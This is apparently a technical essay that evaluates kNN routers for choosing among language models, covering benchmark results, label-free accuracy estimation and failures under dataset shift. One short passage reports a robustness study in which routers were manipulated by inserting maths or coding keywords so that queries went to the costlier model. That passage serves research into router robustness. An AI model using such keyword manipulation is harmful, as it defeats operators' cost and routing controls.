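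The evidence from MixInstruct doesn't have the first problem, because every test query was compared with the same 100,000 records. The router chose a model for each query, and over the whole test set the chosen answers had a BERTScore of 74.75, against 77.67 for the query oracle. Shnitzer and colleagues then kept only the test queries whose average distance to their nearest records fell below a limit. As they lowered the limit, the router came closer to the oracle. But the models may differ less on queries in regions with many records, which would narrow the gap for any method. The test queries also come from the same sources as the records, so the experiment shows the benefit of dense records but not how the router would perform on an unfamiliar dataset.

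The insurer can sensibly compare u(d′), the distance for its claims questions, with the 28 distances computed without any returned samples. If u(d′) is larger than nearly all of them, the insurer should use the model that is best on average or label some questions.

### Other ways to estimate accuracy without labels

Researchers were estimating classifiers' accuracy on unlabelled data years before anyone routed language models this way. A router's owner could apply their methods to the correctness predictor to get p. Applying them directly to the language models instead would make the predictor unnecessary.

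Several methods use the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Average thresholded confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), sets a threshold so that the share of labelled examples with confidence above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples. If the classifier is right on 70 percent of the labelled examples and 70 percent have a confidence above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 55 percent of the new examples exceed it, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 55 percent. A simpler method, difference of confidences, compares the average confidence on the old and new data.

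Shnitzer and colleagues considered the threshold hard to apply to kNN predictors. With five neighbours, the vote can only be 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the predictor has three levels of confidence. If 30 percent of the benchmark votes are 5–0, 35 percent are 4–1 and 35 percent are 3–2, a threshold can leave only 0, 30, 65 or 100 percent of the queries above it, and none of these matches a predictor accuracy of 59 percent.

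Agreement-based methods train two copies of a classifier on different samples of the data. As *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (2023) recounts, the rate at which the copies disagree on new data tracks their accuracy. Nobody can train a second copy of each language model for this purpose. An owner could split the benchmark records in two and build a kNN predictor from each half with little computation, but if both halves contain the same kinds of question and these differ from the insurer's, the two predictors will make the same mistakes and therefore agree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes more generally that agreement can rise under distribution shift even when the predictions are consistently wrong.

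Neighbourhood invariance makes small changes to each input and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. A cropped image of a cat still shows a cat, but changing one word in a maths problem can change the correct answer. Shnitzer and colleagues therefore thought it too hard to find suitable changes for every kind of task in a benchmark. They also objected that the earlier methods ignore how the records are divided into datasets. Their smoother depends on this division because it uses each of the 28 datasets as an example of moving to unfamiliar questions.

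Later tests suggest that they lost little by skipping these methods. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained classifiers. For each dataset they measured the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy across the classifiers, and counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7. Most methods worked when the shift was artificial, such as added noise in CIFAR images, but results on natural shifts were mixed. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and thresholded confidence on 19, but agreement scored −0.64 on a set of tissue images from different hospitals, which means it ranked the classifiers roughly backwards. Both methods were effective on the only two text datasets, where neighbourhood invariance was not tested because of the same difficulty in altering text.

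### Label-free estimates for language models

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, came closest to the smoother's approach. They also learn from datasets with known accuracy and apply the result to an unseen one, but they describe each dataset by percentiles of the language model's confidence scores instead of by distance. They train a small model to predict accuracy from those percentiles. In tests on 91 datasets and four language models, the estimates were on average as accurate as testing the language model on 40 labelled questions. That corresponds to an error of about six points, roughly half the smoother's, although the smoother estimates a different quantity, the predictor's accuracy. No method was reliable in all twelve of their settings.

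An error of six points may still be too large for choosing between good models. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, trained predictors of a classifier's mistakes, counted the predicted mistakes much as S2 counts yeses, and used the counts to rank 15 unlabelled domains. For offensive tweets from 15 cities, the best predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the true one. For reviews in 15 product categories, the highest correlation was 0.39 and most were near zero or negative. The true accuracies varied about half as much between product categories (a standard deviation of 1.5 points) as between cities (2.8), so small errors changed the order. A router ranks models for one dataset rather than domains for one classifier, but small errors can also change the order of models with similar accuracies.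 In the HELM pool, the six models with the highest average accuracy are within five points of one another.

The share of a language model's repeated answers that match can serve as a measure of its confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that this share tracks accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset. However, some models are much more consistent than they are accurate, which distorts comparisons between models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found only a weak link between consistency and correctness in 265,000 sampled answers, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA, an average of 89 percent of GPT-4.1's samples matched its most common answer, against 82 percent for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but the most common answer was right 48 percent of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52 percent for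 GPT-4.1 mini. A router that picked the more consistent model would have chosen GPT-4.1 and gained no accuracy.

Another option is to treat the whole pool's majority answer as correct and score each model against it. This fails when models make the same mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. So on at least 6 percent of the questions, scoring against the majority would have counted the best model's correct answer as an error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, so the problem may be worst among the models an insurer would most like to tell apart.

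Panels of language models that grade the answers have done better. In *CoEval* (2026), a panel's ranking of thirteen models correlated at 0.88 with the true ranking. Giving more weight to questions that separate the models, and to judges that agree with the rest of the panel, raised the correlation to 0.95. But the models ranged from GPT-4o to the very small Llama 3.2 1B, which made much of the ranking easy.

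All of these require running every model in the pool on the new questions, as do the ranking methods that routers are meant to replace, and the panel has to grade the answers. If the insurer is ready to pay for that, it should first consider labelling 40 questions, which would give estimates about as good as those of Fu and colleagues.

### Reweighting the benchmark records

Importance weighting avoids this expense by reusing existing labels. It gives each benchmark query a weight equal to its probability among the new questions divided by its probability in the records. If contract questions make up 10 percent of the records and 60 percent of the insurer's questions, each contract label gets a weight of six. S1 already does something similar, since it weights each benchmark label by how often its query appears among the neighbours.

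Like S1, the method is meant for covariate shift, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as the common assumption in this kind of estimation. Importance weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of question in the new dataset must have some chance of appearing in the records.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to coding benchmarks. It estimated the weights from prompt embeddings and predicted four CodeLlama models' scores on one group of benchmarks from their scores on another. The predictions were off by an average of 1.1 points on a measure of how closely the generated code resembles a reference solution.

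However, the benchmarks seem to have been an easy test. Linear regression, one of the rival methods, was off by 1.7 points on average, and its errors in the two directions were equal and opposite, such as −3.4 and +3.4 points. This would happen if a method predicted the average score from the old benchmark. The two groups of benchmarks must therefore have had nearly equal average scores, and reweighting removed only about a third of a small difference.

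Importance weights can become useless when the old and new data are less similar. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) used importance weighting to recalibrate language models that act as judges for a new kind of text. In the typical case, a classifier could tell the old texts from the new ones perfectly, so they had no measurable overlap. After the researchers limited extreme weights, a standard precaution, the weights were almost equal. The typical effective sample size (the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative) was 23.9 out of 24, and the weighted result matched the unweighted one.

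Shi and colleagues suggest treating widely varying weights as a warning that the old and new data don't match. But they also limit extreme weights, which can make the weights nearly equal and hide the mismatch even when the old and new data don't overlap at all. The dataset distance u(d′) is a better check in this case because it increases as the new questions get farther from the records.

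## Tests on datasets held out from the benchmark

Shnitzer and colleagues tested the three scores by holding out each of the 29 HELM datasets in turn. The router had the records of all 18 models on the other 28 datasets, but no labels for the held-out one. The models were all open and had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, a rough guide to running cost. The router used five neighbours per question and chose one model for the whole dataset, and the researchers then measured that model's accuracy.

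The table gives averages over the 29 runs. Llama 2 70B was the best model on average. The correlations compare a method's scores for the 18 models with their true accuracies on the held-out dataset. Pearson correlation uses the values, while Spearman uses only their order. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, compares the chosen model with Llama 2 70B on the datasets where the method picked a different model.

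| Method | Accuracy of chosen model | Pearson | Spearman | Average size (billion parameters) | Chose Llama 2 70B (% of datasets) | Gain where it chose another model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.662 | 0.685 | 0.465 | 40.3 | 17 | −3.1 |
| S2 | 0.676 | 0.636 | 0.468 | 44.3 | 10 | −1.3 |
| S3 | 0.694 | 0.727 | 0.492 | 49.8 | 48 | +1.2 |
| S3 with the true p | 0.735 | 0.799 | 0.596 | 33.8 | 22 | +6.0 |
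| Log-likelihood | 0.684 | 0.714 | 0.459 | – | 10 | −0.4 |
| Best model on average | 0.688 | – | – | 70.0 | 100 | – |
| Dataset oracle | 0.773 | – | – | 29.1 | 21 | +10.7 |

The log-likelihood method ranks models by the probability each assigns to its own answers. It required running all 18 models (347 billion parameters in total) but did slightly worse than Llama 2 70B.

In the table, routing beats every single model only with S3, and only by 0.6 points, although Shnitzer and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. With S1 or S2, the insurer would have done better using Llama 2 70B without the router. With S3, the router kept Llama 2 70B on 14 of the 29 datasets and gained an average of 1.2 points on the other 15. Seven more correct answers on a single dataset of 40 questions would be enough to produce the whole gain.

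### What the neighbours contributed

The yes-or-no predictor was right 59 percent of the time. The average accuracy of the 18 models over the 29 datasets was also 59 percent, so always predicting yes would have been right equally often.

S1's choices scored 0.662, while a model picked at random would have averaged 0.593, so the neighbours carried some information. But S1 may mostly have learned which models are strong overall. Ranking the models by average accuracy gives the same information with less noise, and the top-ranked model scored 0.688.

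The Pearson correlation of 0.727 may likewise come almost entirely from the wide gap between the pool's weak and strong models. The Spearman correlations were all below 0.6, which suggests that the scores were worse at ordering models of similar strength. The researchers did not report the correlation for simply ranking models by average accuracy, which a fair comparison would need.

S3 also chose smaller models, averaging 49.8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, but size alone is a weak argument for the router because some small models in the pool were good. Flan-UL2, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 0.668, so always using it would have beaten S1 at half the size. Choosing at random between Flan-UL2 and Llama 2 70B, in proportions that match S2's average size, would have scored 0.678, slightly more than S2. Matching S3's average size instead would have scored 0.680, about 1.4 points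 less than S3.

### What the true p reveals

Llama 2 70B was 8.5 points behind the dataset oracle. S3 recovered 0.6 of these points, or 4.7 when the researchers gave it the true value of p for each model. The 4.1-point difference comes from errors in estimating p, so Shnitzer and colleagues encourage work on better ways to estimate it.

Giving S3 the true p helps it a lot, because p is calculated from the held-out dataset's own labels and can reveal the accuracy the router needs to estimate. If the neighbours produce a yes for a model on every question, the predictor is right exactly when the model is right, so p and S3 both equal the model's accuracy. If the neighbours produce a no on every question, p equals one minus the accuracy, and S3 is again exactly right. In less extreme cases, p still narrows the range of possible accuracies. For example, a model with yeses on 90 percent of the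 questions and a p of 0.7 must have an accuracy between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score of 0.735 therefore shows that errors in p worsen the results a lot, but it doesn't show that a better estimator could prevent most of that loss. For a model with nearly all yeses or nearly all noes, estimating p precisely is as hard as estimating the model's accuracy directly.

### Forty questions per dataset

On one of the eleven HELM datasets with 40 questions, a model with an accuracy of 0.69 has a standard error of √(0.69 × 0.31 / 40), or about 7 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that comparing two models on the same questions helps, because a question that is hard for both no longer adds noise to the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons. When the two models are close in accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about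 √(c/n), where n is the number of questions and c is the share that exactly one of the models gets right. With 40 questions and a c of 0.3, this is about 9 points, so one model would need about seven more correct answers than the other for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Averaging over 29 datasets reduces the noise, but the 9,946 questions give only about the precision of 2,400 equally weighted ones, because every dataset counts equally. A question in a 40-question dataset has 25 times the weight of a question in a dataset of 1,000. The eleven small datasets hold 4 percent of the questions and produce nearly 80 percent of the sampling variance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

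S3 leads Llama 2 70B by 0.6 points. The two can differ only on the 15 datasets where S3 chose another model. If those datasets are a typical mix of sizes and c is 0.3, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.8 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly −1.0 to +2.2. The data are therefore consistent with a small loss as well as a modest gain.

This interval reflects only the choice of questions within the 29 datasets. The insurer wants to know how the router will do on another dataset, and results vary between datasets. If switching away from Llama 2 70B typically raises or lowers accuracy by ten points, which is plausible given how far the dataset oracle is ahead, the standard error rises to 1.3 points. It would then take nearly 600 held-out datasets for a 0.6-point gain to reach two standard errors.

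The winner's curse also inflates the dataset oracle's score, which is the highest of 18 noisy figures on each dataset. If all 18 models were equally good and made independent mistakes, the oracle would still beat any one of them by about 8 points on datasets of these sizes, nearly the whole 8.5-point gap in the table. The effect is smaller here because real models share many mistakes and most of this pool is well below the top. Even with six equally good models that share half of their sampling variance, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points. Some of the gap in the table must be real, but a better router could probably gain a good deal less than 8.5 points. The score of S3 with the true p is inflated in the same way, because its p comes from the same labels.

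Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured this effect in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They compared five copies of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. An oracle choosing among the copies appeared to gain 0.113, but a test that redistributed the results among the copies reproduced 0.096 of this gap, so most of the apparent specialisation was noise.

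The HELM comparison puts the router at a disadvantage because Shnitzer and colleagues picked the baseline, Llama 2 70B, by its average over all 29 datasets, including the held-out one. Its chat version was only 0.001 behind on average, or about three points in total across the 29 datasets. Whenever Llama 2 70B led the chat version by more than this on the held-out dataset, a user with only the other 28 datasets would have picked the chat version and done worse. So the baseline's 0.688 is somewhat higher than a real user would have achieved, and S3's lead over a realistic baseline may be larger than 0.6 points.

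### One model per query on MixInstruct

Shnitzer and colleagues also tested the neighbour lookup on MixInstruct, choosing a model separately for each query. Jiang, Ren and Lin built this benchmark in *LLM-Blender* (2023) from 110,000 instructions and the answers of eleven open models. The instructions come from four public collections, one of which supplies 70 percent. Jiang and colleagues split the instructions at random into 100,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, so the test queries are in-distribution.

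The router picked the model with the highest average BERTScore over ten neighbours. The table compares the router with always using one model and with ranking methods that take every model's answer as input. BARTScore and BLEURT, like BERTScore, measure how well an answer matches a reference. Higher scores are better on all three, so −3.14 is better than −3.40.

| Method | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | Model calls per query |
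|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.36 | −3.76 | −0.77 | 1 |
| Always Vicuna | 69.60 | −3.44 | −0.61 | 1 |
| Always Open Assistant | 74.68 | −3.45 | −0.39 | 1 |
| kNN router | 74.75 | −3.40 | −0.38 | 2 |
| Log-likelihood | 65.83 | −4.12 | −0.96 | 11 |
| MLM-Scoring | 64.77 | −4.03 | −0.88 | 11 |
| SimCLS | 73.14 | −3.22 | −0.38 | 11 |
| SummaReranker | 71.60 | −3.25 | −0.41 | 11 |
| PairRanker | 72.97 | −3.14 | −0.37 | 11 |
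| Query oracle | 77.67 | −2.87 | −0.15 | 11 |

The router beat Open Assistant, the best single model, by 0.07 points of BERTScore, about 2 percent of the distance to the oracle. It was also slightly ahead on the other two metrics. With 5,000 test queries, a lead of 0.07 reaches two standard errors only if the per-query difference in score has a standard deviation below about 2.5 points, including zeros for queries where the router chose Open Assistant. This is possible if the router chose Open Assistant for nearly every query, which would mean it did little routing.

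Three of the four trained rankers beat the router on BARTScore, by 0.15 to 0.26, and PairRanker also beat it narrowly on BLEURT. This is partly because the router chose by BERTScore, while Jiang and colleagues trained PairRanker on BARTScore, and each did best on its own target. The oracle row hides this effect of the target metric because it combines three oracles, one for each metric. The oracle that maximises BERTScore gets −3.17 on BARTScore, slightly worse than PairRanker.

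The router's clear advantage is that it makes two calls per query, while PairRanker makes eleven. PairRanker's most accurate form also runs a smaller ranking model on up to 110 ordered pairs of answers.

BERTScore may not have been worth maximising. Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare every pair of answers to each test instruction and ranked the models by their number of wins. Open Assistant had an average rank of 3.90, where 1 is best. The BERTScore oracle, which always picks the answer with the highest BERTScore, had an average rank of 3.88, so even a router that matched it perfectly would have ranked almost no better than Open Assistant alone. PairRanker reached 3.20. The correlation between BERTScore and ChatGPT's ranking was only 0.32. An owner who builds a router from graded records should first check that the grade reflects what users want.

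### What later studies confirm

All the models in both experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the accuracy figures are only of historical interest. It is more useful to ask whether the pattern of results holds for newer models and larger tests.

Choosing a model for each kind of question still offers a potential gain. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 294 questions of seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran every question twice and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model answered 245 questions correctly, and choosing the best model for each task type raised this to 266, a gain of 7 percentage points. But Lee chose the models using the same 294 questions, with only 42 per type, so the gain is partly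 luck, like the HELM oracle's. It is also an upper limit that assumes the labels are already available, and the insurer doesn't have them.

Lee's repeated runs show another source of noise that the HELM experiment does not account for. Between runs, 5.4 percent of the correctness labels changed, even though the settings were identical and the sampling temperature was 0, which should make answers nearly repeatable. At that rate, about two labels in a 40-question dataset would change, and a model's accuracy would typically move by 3 or 4 points. The HELM models may have been more stable, since Lee reached his models through an online gateway. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* also finds that labels from a single run can change when the prompt is reworded or the model answers again.

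The top-ranked single model also varies more than it appears to in the HELM table. In Lee's data, five different models ranked first, depending on the scoring rule and the language. A router that beats one of them by half a point might lose to another under a slightly different scoring rule.

Routers have also typically gained little over a single model. Shihab and colleagues compared each router, on four familiar datasets, with whichever of their eight small models had done best on separate questions from the same dataset. A kNN router averaged 70.0 percent and the single models 69.9. Their best router, a text encoder trained for routing, reached 71.9 percent. After correcting for having tried eleven policies, including the eight that always use one model, they could not rule out a true gain of zero for the best policy on any of the four datasets.

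The claim that matters most to the insurer, that using benchmark records to choose a model can beat always using the best single model on an unfamiliar dataset, has held up worst. The HELM test was easier than it looks because 21 of the 29 datasets have closely related datasets in the records. When the researchers held out one of the five MMLU subjects, the other four stayed in the records, with the same multiple-choice format. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) held out whole collections, such as all of MMLU, and no router they tested beat the best single model on accuracy alone.

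## Why neighbours mislead on unseen datasets

Benchmark records may not carry over to a new dataset when a kNN router uses them, because the router compares embeddings, and a model's chance of a correct answer for a given embedding can differ between datasets. For an exact text, that chance is the same in the insurer's files as in a benchmark, as long as the prompt and the grading match.

### Different questions in the same region

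An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. Two questions on the same subject can lie close together even if one asks for a choice among four options and the other for a worked calculation. Write z for a small region of the embedding space. For a given model,

P(correct | z) = Σ P(correct | x) · P(x | z), summed over the texts x in the region

The model's chance of answering a given text correctly, P(correct | x), is the same in the benchmark and the insurer's files, but the mix of texts in the region, P(x | z), differs. The mix wouldn't matter if the model had the same chance on every text in the region. Two different texts rarely get identical embeddings, but a router that averages over 5 or 100 neighbours treats all the texts in that neighbourhood as alike.

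The table shows a hypothetical region where 90 percent of the benchmark queries are multiple-choice, while 90 percent of the new queries ask for a free-form answer.

| | Share of records | Share of new queries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Free-form | 10% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on the records | | | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on the new queries | | | 0.44 | 0.60 |

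The router picks model A, which leads by 16 points in the records but trails by 16 points on the new queries. More benchmark records of the same mix would only bring the estimate for A closer to 0.76. The dataset distance doesn't reveal the error either, because the neighbours may be very close. With a milder change, where 60 percent of the new queries were multiple-choice, A's true accuracy would be 0.64. The estimate would then be 12 points too high, but A would still be the right choice.

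Yes-or-no predictions also get worse. *AdaNPC* (2023), a study of kNN classifiers on shifted data, uses the fact that a kNN prediction can differ from the best possible one only if the error in the neighbours' average is at least the distance between the true chance and one half. For model A, the true chance is 0.44, which is 0.06 from one half, and the neighbours' average is 0.32 too high. The router therefore predicts yes for every query in the region and is right 44 percent of the time, while always predicting no would be right 56 percent of the time.

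### Where the records are sparse

Theorists have mostly studied a different problem, in which the chance of a correct answer at each point is the same for old and new queries, but the new ones fall where old ones are rare. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) describes this mismatch with a number γ, the transfer exponent. Roughly, the share of old queries within a small radius r of a new query is at least r^γ times the share of new queries there, up to a constant. At γ = 0, old queries are about as dense as new ones everywhere. The larger γ is, the faster the old queries thin out close to the new ones.

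In their result, n benchmark labels help about as much as n^(d₀ / (d₀ + γ/α)) labels from the new dataset. Here α measures how smoothly the chance of a correct answer varies, and d₀ grows with the number of dimensions. If there are ten dimensions and the chance changes in proportion to distance, α is 1 and d₀ is 12 in the simpler of their two cases. The table applies the formula to 10,000 benchmark labels, leaving out constants.

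| Transfer exponent γ | Equivalent labels from the new dataset |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | about 2,700 |
| 5 | about 670 |
| 10 | about 150 |
| 20 | about 30 |

These figures are for the hardest problems that meet the assumptions, so the loss is smaller for easier ones. The figures still show why a large benchmark can be of little use to the insurer if most of its queries are unlike the insurer's.

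Kpotufe and Martinet also consider new queries outside the region the records cover, where the best method sets k from the number of new labels alone. The insurer has no new labels, so it can't learn anything about those questions from this theory.

A fixed k also works poorly when the records are unevenly spread. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses a larger k where the old data are denser around the query. In ten dimensions, ignoring a logarithmic factor, its formula halves k where the records are 64 times sparser. Even so, the neighbours there are about 40 percent farther away than in the dense region.

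Adding records reduces sparseness by bringing the neighbours closer, but it can't correct an error caused by a hidden mixture, such as an estimate of 0.76 for a model whose true accuracy on the new mix is 0.44. Kpotufe and Martinet also treat a version of the hidden-mixture case, in which the chances at the same point differ between the old and new data by at most a fixed amount. In the table of models A and B, that amount is 0.32 for A.

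### Neighbours from the wrong dataset

Torti and colleagues looked at which queries a kNN router retrieves. They used RouterBench, with 34,771 queries from seven datasets, and SPROUT, with 43,887 queries from six. Their encoder was GTE-Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to place similar texts close together. For each query, they found the 100 nearest others and counted how many came from the same dataset.

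With random splits, the share was 95.5 percent on RouterBench and 97.3 percent on SPROUT, compared with about 30 percent expected for queries drawn at random. A much smaller encoder gave about 90 percent on both, so the pattern doesn't depend on one encoder.

Simple routers do well on familiar queries partly because a query's embedding reveals which dataset it came from. A simple classifier identified the dataset from the embedding more than 99.9 percent of the time. A table listing the best model for each dataset did nearly as well as kNN, so most of what kNN gained from the neighbours was the identity of the dataset. On accuracy alone, both scored 0.7925 on RouterBench, and on SPROUT the table scored 0.8614 and kNN 0.8665.

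Torti and colleagues then removed each dataset in turn and searched the remaining datasets for its queries' nearest neighbours. On average, a single dataset supplied 78.4 percent of a query's 100 neighbours on RouterBench and 84.1 percent on SPROUT.

This would be harmless if the dataset that supplied the neighbours were a good guide to the models' relative strengths. To check, the researchers predicted the models' performance on the held-out queries from each remaining dataset separately, using the 100 nearest queries within it. They then compared the dataset that supplied the most neighbours in the ordinary search with the most informative dataset, the one that best predicted how much better or worse each model would do than the pool's average.

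| Accuracy only (λ = 0) | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out datasets | 7 | 6 |
| Most informative dataset supplied the most neighbours | 0 times | 2 times |
| Average retrieval rank of the most informative dataset | 3.14 of 6 | 3.00 of 5 |
| Rank expected by chance | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Proximity therefore did about as well as chance at finding the most useful dataset. The test is small, and two datasets can be almost equally informative, so which one ranks first may be partly luck. An average rank so close to chance is stronger evidence, though seven and six datasets are too few to rule out a modest connection.

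Most neighbours of the word problems in GSM8K came from MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions include several maths subjects, but the most informative dataset for GSM8K was MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended prompts. When the researchers held out MT-Bench, its neighbours came mainly from MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. Of the six possible sources, GSM8K was the most informative for MT-Bench, while HellaSwag ranked fifth and MMLU last. GSM8K and MT-Bench cover different subjects, but both call for free-form answers.

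### kNN against a single model

The same experiments compared kNN (k = 100) with the realistic version of the baseline, a single model chosen on the remaining datasets. The researchers repeated the comparison for thirteen values of the cost penalty λ from 0 to 500. Prices are in dollars, so at λ = 100 a cost of one cent cancels out one correct answer.

| Benchmark and score | Test | Best single model | kNN | Difference (points) |
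|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, accuracy only | Random split | 0.7922 | 0.7925 | 0.0 |
| RouterBench, accuracy only | Held-out datasets | 0.7921 | 0.7900 | −0.2 |
| SPROUT, accuracy only | Random split | 0.8434 | 0.8665 | +2.3 |
| SPROUT, accuracy only | Held-out datasets | 0.8445 | 0.8035 | −4.1 |
| RouterBench, average over λ | Random split | 0.6994 | 0.7282 | +2.9 |
| RouterBench, average over λ | Held-out datasets | 0.6618 | 0.6615 | 0.0 |
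| SPROUT, average over λ | Random split | 0.7868 | 0.8187 | +3.2 |
| SPROUT, average over λ | Held-out datasets | 0.7575 | 0.7529 | −0.5 |

On SPROUT, holding out the dataset turned a gain of 2.3 points into a loss of 4.1, the equivalent of about 1,800 correct answers. On RouterBench, there was no accuracy gain even without the holdout.

kNN only tied with the baseline on average over λ, and even this average makes kNN look better than it was, because leaving out a dataset also hurts the baseline. Leaving out a large dataset can change which model appears to offer the best value. At λ = 75 on RouterBench, the single model chosen without the held-out dataset scored 0.4959, while the one chosen using all seven datasets scored 0.6490.

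At λ = 0, no router beat the single-model baseline on either benchmark. Four routers that used the same embeddings as kNN scored exactly 0.7921 on RouterBench, as they would if they sent every query to the baseline's model. On SPROUT, the best router, a linear model, scored 0.8328, which was 1.2 points below the baseline. The routers that Torti and colleagues built on a different kind of embedding also scored below the baseline.

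On held-out queries, kNN also predicted correctness less accurately than a baseline that ignores the query and gives each model its average result over the remaining datasets. The researchers compared the two using the squared error between each prediction and the recorded result, averaged over models and queries.

| Mean squared error in predicted correctness | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
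| 100 nearest queries | 0.206 | 0.207 |
| 100 nearest queries with the same answer format | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| Each model's average | 0.190 | 0.192 |

With yes-or-no labels, predicting 0.5 every time would give a mean squared error of 0.25. Sampling noise in 100 neighbours adds at most 0.0025, too little to explain why kNN did worse than the plain averages. Most of the extra error must come from retrieving the wrong kind of query.

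The evidence covers thirteen held-out datasets, one main encoder and models from 2023 and 2024. As with HELM, the confidence intervals don't show how much the results would vary with other datasets.

### The part played by answer format

Torti and colleagues found that the semantic embeddings often failed to capture question format. They labelled each dataset as multiple-choice or free-form and measured the share of a held-out query's neighbours that had the same label. The share was 76.4 percent on RouterBench and 58.9 percent on SPROUT, compared with about 51 and 39 percent for random draws from the remaining datasets. The encoder was therefore sensitive to format but far from reliable at matching it.

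A random split hides this weakness because nearly all of a query's neighbours come from its own dataset. A dataset usually has one format, so the neighbours share the query's format whether or not the encoder captures it.

Question format can affect both correctness and cost. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right about a quarter of the time, but guessing rarely gives the right number in a word problem. Free-form answers also tend to be longer, and providers charge by length, so cost estimates based on multiple-choice neighbours can be too low for free-form questions.

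To separate format from other features, the researchers kept the same encoder but retrieved only neighbours with the same format as the query. On RouterBench, this cut the squared error in predicted cost by two thirds and raised the average score over λ from 0.6615 to 0.6974. On SPROUT, the average rose only from 0.7529 to 0.7584.

Restricting the format improved the predictions of correctness on both benchmarks but didn't help when only accuracy counted. The score at λ = 0 went from 0.7900 to 0.7902 on RouterBench and fell from 0.8035 to 0.7972 on SPROUT. Free-form questions are probably harder for most models, so the correction lowers many estimates together and leaves their order much the same. The invented region with models A and B shows how format could reverse the choice between two models, but these results don't show that it often does. The restriction also changes which datasets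 supply the neighbours, so even the gain on RouterBench may not come from format alone.

### Task type or source dataset

Neighbours from the wrong dataset mislead a router so badly because most of the information it can use seems to come from the type of question. In Lee's test of fourteen models, the best single model missed 29 questions that another model answered correctly. Choosing one model for each task type recovered 21 of them. Choosing by both task type and language recovered 23, while choosing by language alone recovered only three.

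Seven of the eight questions that routing by task type failed to recover were coding problems, so a router that looked at individual questions could have added very little outside coding. Part of the gain from task type is luck, but the difference from routing by language is large.

Each task type in Lee's study came from a single dataset, so the result does not show whether the task or the dataset matters. If the task matters, a router could recognise that an insurance question calls for arithmetic and use records of arithmetic problems from other datasets. But if the dataset's wording, format or grading method matters, what the router learns about one dataset may not apply to another on the same subject. Lee notes that separating the two explanations would take at least two datasets for each task type.

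The poor results on held-out datasets fit the second explanation better, but they aren't conclusive. RouterBench and SPROUT contain only a few datasets each, so the remaining datasets may not have included a task similar to the held-out one. The insurer has a similar problem if no benchmark in its records requires models to apply the wording of a policy to a set of facts.

### Words that change the choice

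Surface features can also mislead a router within a single question. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) tested three routers that choose between a strong and a weak model. The routers were trained on 80,000 human comparisons of models' answers and 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

The researchers gave these routers very easy tasks that the weak model could handle as well as the strong one, such as adding a few numbers or sorting a short list in a given programming language. The routers still sent 92 to 100 percent of the simple code and arithmetic queries to the strong model. They appear to have learned to send maths and code to the strong model regardless of difficulty.

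The researchers then added words related to maths or coding to questions about other subjects, such as writing and role-play. The routers had been sending these questions to the weak model, but now sent an average of 98 percent of them to the strong one.

The test sets were not unusually far from the training data. The simple code problems were the closest, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to their nearest training example, yet the routers unnecessarily sent nearly all of them to the strong model. Kassem and colleagues found no evidence that greater similarity improved routing.

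They did not run the keyword test on plain kNN. The closest evidence comes from Huot and colleagues, whose kNN routers often chose a different model after a typo or a paraphrase, but those edits did not change the subject. kNN is probably vulnerable to keywords too, since the encoder groups queries so strongly by subject. An insurance claims question that mentions a loss of £3,200 and an excess of £250 might be placed near arithmetic word problems, even if the hard part is deciding whether the policy covers the loss. No one has measured how often this happens or how often it would change the chosen model.

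### Memorised questions

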